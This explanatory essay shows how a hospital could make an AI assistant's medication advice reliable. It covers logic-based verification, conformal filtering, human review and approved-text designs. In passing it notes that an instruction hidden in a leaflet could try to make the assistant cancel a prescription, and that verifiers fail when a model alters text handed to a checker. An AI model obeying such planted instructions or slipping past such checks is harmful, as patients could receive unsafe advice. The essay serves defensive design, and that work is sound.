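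A predefined output format is useful mainly because ordinary code can act on the result. On its own, it does little for Edith Marlowe. If the model has to answer "yes", "no" or "ask a pharmacist" to whether she can take ibuprofen, the format permits "yes" even when it is wrong. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that used structured inputs to write heart-scan reports for patients in a predefined format. One report still wrongly mentioned treatment with a pacemaker.

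Hospitals in Taiwan stopped using a language model to report vital signs in nursing handover notes because it sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. The developers first told the model not to add new values and had nurses confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They now display the recorded vital signs directly and use the model only for narrative text.

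Code could likewise calculate how long Marlowe has until her next tablet. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that this kind of recalculation guarantees that the computation is correct, but not that the answer is. If her doctor changed her tablet times by phone last week and nobody updated the record, the advice will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

Access rights can limit the model's actions as well as the records it receives. If the assistant has no permission to change prescriptions, an instruction hidden in a leaflet can't make it cancel one.

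### Turning a policy into logic

None of these restrictions can tell whether a freely written reply is correct. Logic-based checking attempts this for policies that people can state as rules. The best-documented product is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

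1. A language model reads the policy document in pieces and writes formal rules. It also writes a list of variables, each with a type and a description.
2. People who know the policy can review, test and correct the rules.
3. When the assistant drafts a reply, three language models separately translate the question and reply into premises (facts about the case) and claims.
4. Software compares the translations. By default, it accepts one only if all three agree in meaning.
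5. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests each claim against the rules and premises.

The solver's verdict depends on two questions. Given the rules and premises, can the claim be true, and can it be false?

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
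| No | No | Impossible, because the premises contradict the rules |

Suppose the hospital turns the NHS advice on ibuprofen into this rule:

(=> (and takesApixaban (not doctorAgreed)) (not mayTakeIbuprofen))

In words, a patient who takes apixaban must not take ibuprofen unless their doctor has agreed. The reply to Marlowe gives the premise that she takes apixaban and the claim that she may take ibuprofen. The verdict is "satisfiable" because the claim could be true if her doctor has agreed. The solver returns one situation in which the claim holds and one in which it doesn't, so the hospital can see what information is missing. If the application adds from her record that her doctor hasn't agreed, the verdict becomes "invalid".

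The hospital's application then has to withhold the reply itself because the product only returns findings, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. The product also works only in English and can't check a reply while it streams.

A solver can find exceptions that a language model misses. An and colleagues describe a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. With the full senior discount, the fee is $35.75 including tax, so a chatbot answers that she can't afford it. But she can buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using the credit reduces her discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. Two Claude models classified the chatbot's answer as valid, while the solver found the cheaper way to pay.

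### Errors in translation

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the solver's result is correct if the translation is correct, but the translation can contain errors because language models produce it. These errors can occur in translating either the policy or the reply.

When An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy, the software turned an early sentence into a rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. It didn't connect this rule to the exceptions listed later, such as the one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. Other passages were ambiguous, and only someone who knew the airline's intentions could resolve the ambiguity. A hospital leaflet that warns against ibuprofen in one section and lists exceptions in another could cause the same problem.

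Parts of the reply can also go untranslated. If the hospital's policy has no variable for ibuprofen, the solver can't test the dangerous sentence, and the advice about the missed tablet may still come back as "valid". The product lists the untranslated parts, so the application should hold back any reply that contains them.

A verifier that uses logic can still fail at the steps that rely on a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested one such system, which checks whether a text follows its instructions. In all 23 cases where the system wrongly approved a text, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checker, and the altered version met the instructions. The 18 wrong rejections also came from steps that used a language model.

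Even when the translation into logic is perfect, a logical check can approve a misleading reply. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people routinely infer more from a sentence than logic does. Suppose the rules establish that Marlowe can take paracetamol. It follows logically that "she can take paracetamol or she can take ibuprofen", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. But if the assistant tells her "You can take paracetamol or ibuprofen", she will think both are safe. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model look for such misreadings, which would add a heuristic check after the logical one.

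### Amazon's 99% claim

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and the company repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. Nobody outside Amazon seems to have published a test of the product, so the best evidence is the paper by An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon.

The researchers took questions and answers about policy documents and made some of the answers wrong, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. They tested each of 563 items three times, using rules that nobody had reviewed. For comparison, they had a language model judge the same answers, with three votes that all had to agree.

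| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 317 of 1,131 | 27 of 558 | 7.8% |
| Model judge, three votes agree | 366 of 1,131 | 30 of 558 | 7.6% |

The paper reports 99.4% "soundness" for the first method, which it defines as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The first method's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%, because it failed to approve 85% of the valid answers.

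With one translation, the logical check was no more precise than the judge. Most of the reduction in wrong approvals came from requiring three translations to agree, which also cut correct approvals nearly in half. This test therefore gives little reason to think the solver makes the whole system much more reliable than a cautious judge, at least with unreviewed rules.

The check could still be useful where few replies are bad. If 2% of the hospital's 10,000 daily replies were bad and the check's error rates carried over, it would approve about 1,470 replies, of which three or four would be bad. That is roughly one in 410, compared with one in 50 before checking. The hospital would need another way to handle the other 8,500 or so.

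Reviewing the rules helps. In the Ryanair case, several person-hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to zero. But the test contained only 18 answers that the check should have rejected. By the same calculation as for the pharmacists' samples, zero mistakes in 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%. The review held back only about a third of the test items, which also makes the result look better than it is.

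An application can also use the solver's feedback to revise a reply. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that passed the solver's check from 9% to 46%. But the revised answers went through the same check, so some may have passed because of a translation error. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, so several rounds would be a long wait for Marlowe.

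### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods can guarantee that the average error rate stays below a level the hospital chooses, but they don't prove that a particular reply is correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that removes doubtful claims from a reply.

Suppose pharmacists label every claim in nine old replies as true or false, and a check gives each claim a score from 0 to 1. For each reply, the hospital writes down the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if there isn't one. Removing all claims up to that score would remove every false claim from that reply. In order, the nine values are:

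0, 0, 0, 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58, 0.83

The hospital chooses an error level α, the largest share of filtered replies that it will allow to contain a false claim. With n labelled replies, the threshold is the value at this position, rounded up:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

For α = 20%, the threshold is the eighth value (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.58. The application removes every claim that scores 0.58 or less. If Marlowe's three claims about the missed tablet score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94 and the ibuprofen claim scores 0.12, the application removes only the ibuprofen claim.

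The guarantee assumes that the new reply resembles the old ones closely enough that its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are put in order. This assumption is called exchangeability. If it holds, the new reply's value has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a threshold of 0.58 removes all the reply's false claims. The guarantee holds even if the check's scores are poor, but poor scores make the application delete more true claims.

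A guarantee of 80% doesn't help a hospital whose replies are already free of unsupported claims 98% of the time. Even a 5% error level would give a threshold of about 0, so the filter would remove almost nothing. The hospital would need at least 999 labelled replies to guarantee no more than one bad reply in 1,000, and at least 99,999 for one in 100,000. With exactly 999, the threshold would be the highest score of any false claim among them. If that score were 0.96, the application would delete two of the three correct claims in Marlowe's reply.

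Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict thresholds left many replies empty at high reliability levels, and the usual measure counts an empty reply as factually correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between reliability and content for assistants that search in several steps. This trade-off also explains why Sinha's conformal threshold flagged every correct answer on HaluEval.

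### Averages and changed populations

A guarantee on the average rate of bad replies can hold even when the assistant serves one group of patients badly. Suppose the hospital's target is at most 1% bad replies, and the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day. Of these, 9,900 answer common questions, and 0.5% of them, or about 50, are bad. The other 100 concern children's doses, and half of them are bad. The total is about 100 bad replies, which meets the target, even though a parent who asks about a child's dose has an even chance of getting bad advice.

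The hospital could calibrate a separate threshold for children's doses, but it would need enough labelled replies for that group. It can't do this for every combination of age, illness and medicine, let alone for each patient. The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible samples of labelled replies, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low until the hospital calibrates again.

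If the population changes, even the average guarantee no longer holds. Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims written by other models. The share of replies without false claims could then fall below the target, especially at strict levels and on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and reliability dropped sharply. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration data restored reliability, but the filter then left many more replies empty.

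A hospital that changes its model, adds a new medicine or opens the assistant to parents should therefore label new replies and recalibrate. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the method's premise fails if the search doesn't find the right evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model enough reference material to answer the question.

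### What human reviewers catch

The hospital could have a pharmacist approve every reply before the application sends it. The software can then guarantee that the pharmacist had a chance to stop a bad reply, but not that they noticed anything wrong.

Reviewers catch many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of clinical speech software, editing by clinicians reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a model's draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the error, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

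Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The same audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and only that one invention. A pharmacist would probably delete "ibuprofen is fine", but might not notice a missing warning about Marlowe's operation unless the screen also shows her discharge note.

Reviewers can also adopt the model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

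*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. With an AI assistant, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who didn't see it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, so the cases themselves must have been misleading. That 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the maker of the assistant was involved in the study.

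Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned screen helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people supervising a programming agent were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. A hospital therefore can't use its pharmacists' confidence to judge how well they review.

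### The cost of review

Reviewing 10,000 replies a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or the full working day of about 42 pharmacists. Two minutes may be optimistic, since clinicians in one simulation cited by *For the record* needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

Drafts can also create work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts a model wrote for them. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, covered in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing.

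Reviewing only doubtful replies saves time if the system can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the hospital's volume, that difference would be 960 replies a day, or 32 hours of pharmacist time. A hospital choosing between two assistants should therefore compare how much review each needs, as well as how often each is right.

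### Rebuilding the hospital's assistant

The hospital can combine these controls by letting the model interpret questions but not write medical advice. Suppose pharmacists write approved answers to 12 kinds of question about each of 40 medicines, 480 in total. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each answer could check them all in 80 hours, whereas nobody could check everything a model might write.

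Marlowe's message would then go through these steps:

1. She logs in. The application gets permission to read her record, but not to change it or open anyone else's.
2. It masks her message and sends it to the model, which can return only medicines and question types from fixed lists. Here it returns "apixaban, missed dose" and "apixaban, painkillers".
3. Ordinary code confirms that she takes apixaban and looks for warnings in her record. If she has an operation tomorrow, the application sends her to a pharmacist.
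4. The application shows her the two topics and asks whether they match her questions.
5. When she confirms, it displays the approved texts. One covers the missed tablet. The other reads: "Don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed to it. You can take paracetamol."

If no topic fits, the application puts her through to a pharmacist.

"Ibuprofen is fine" can now reach her only if a pharmacist approved that sentence. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, and it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model's output. It holds only if the application never displays anything else the model writes. For step 3, someone must also enter warnings from discharge notes in a form that code can read, or a model has to find them.

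The main remaining risk is that the patient sees an approved text for the wrong topic. If a patient writes "I took two this morning by mistake" and the model returns "missed dose", the approved text could tell them to take another tablet. Asking the patient to confirm the topic should catch many such mistakes, but an anxious or confused patient may tap "yes" without reading. The approved text should therefore begin by saying who it is for and what to do after taking too many tablets.

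*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly recommends exact methods for constraints that a program can decide and partly heuristic methods for free text. The hospital could also run the logical check on its 480 texts before publishing them, when a 15-second delay wouldn't matter and a pharmacist could examine every translation.

### What the heuristic checks still do

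Marlowe's message goes to an outside provider, so masking is still needed to protect her identity. It can also be stricter than before, since code applies anything in her record that affects the advice and the model no longer needs her age.

A content classifier can detect signs of an overdose, bleeding or self-harm in patients' messages and direct those patients to urgent help. It will miss some cases, so every approved text should also include the emergency number.

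A model judge can check whether the chosen topics match the message. Suppose the approved texts cover 9,500 of the day's 10,000 questions and the model chooses the wrong topic for 1% of them, or 95. A judge with 80% recall would miss 19 of these errors, some of which patients might notice themselves. With a 5% false positive rate, it would also raise about 470 false alarms. The application could respond to each flag by asking the patient to choose from a longer list of topics. This would take the patient a few seconds and require no pharmacist time, so the hospital could set a much more sensitive threshold than when every flag went to a person.

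The other 500 questions go to pharmacists. Answering them at two minutes each would take about 17 hours of pharmacist time a day. A model can draft the answers, and a groundedness check can highlight claims that the leaflets don't support. Pharmacists should read the leaflet and the patient's record before the draft, because the check will miss some errors. Answers to common questions can become new approved texts.

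The hospital could save those 17 hours by letting the model answer the 500 questions directly. But if 2% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, there would be ten such answers a day, and the groundedness check would miss two of them. The real number would probably be higher, because these are the unusual questions that the pharmacists hadn't prepared for.
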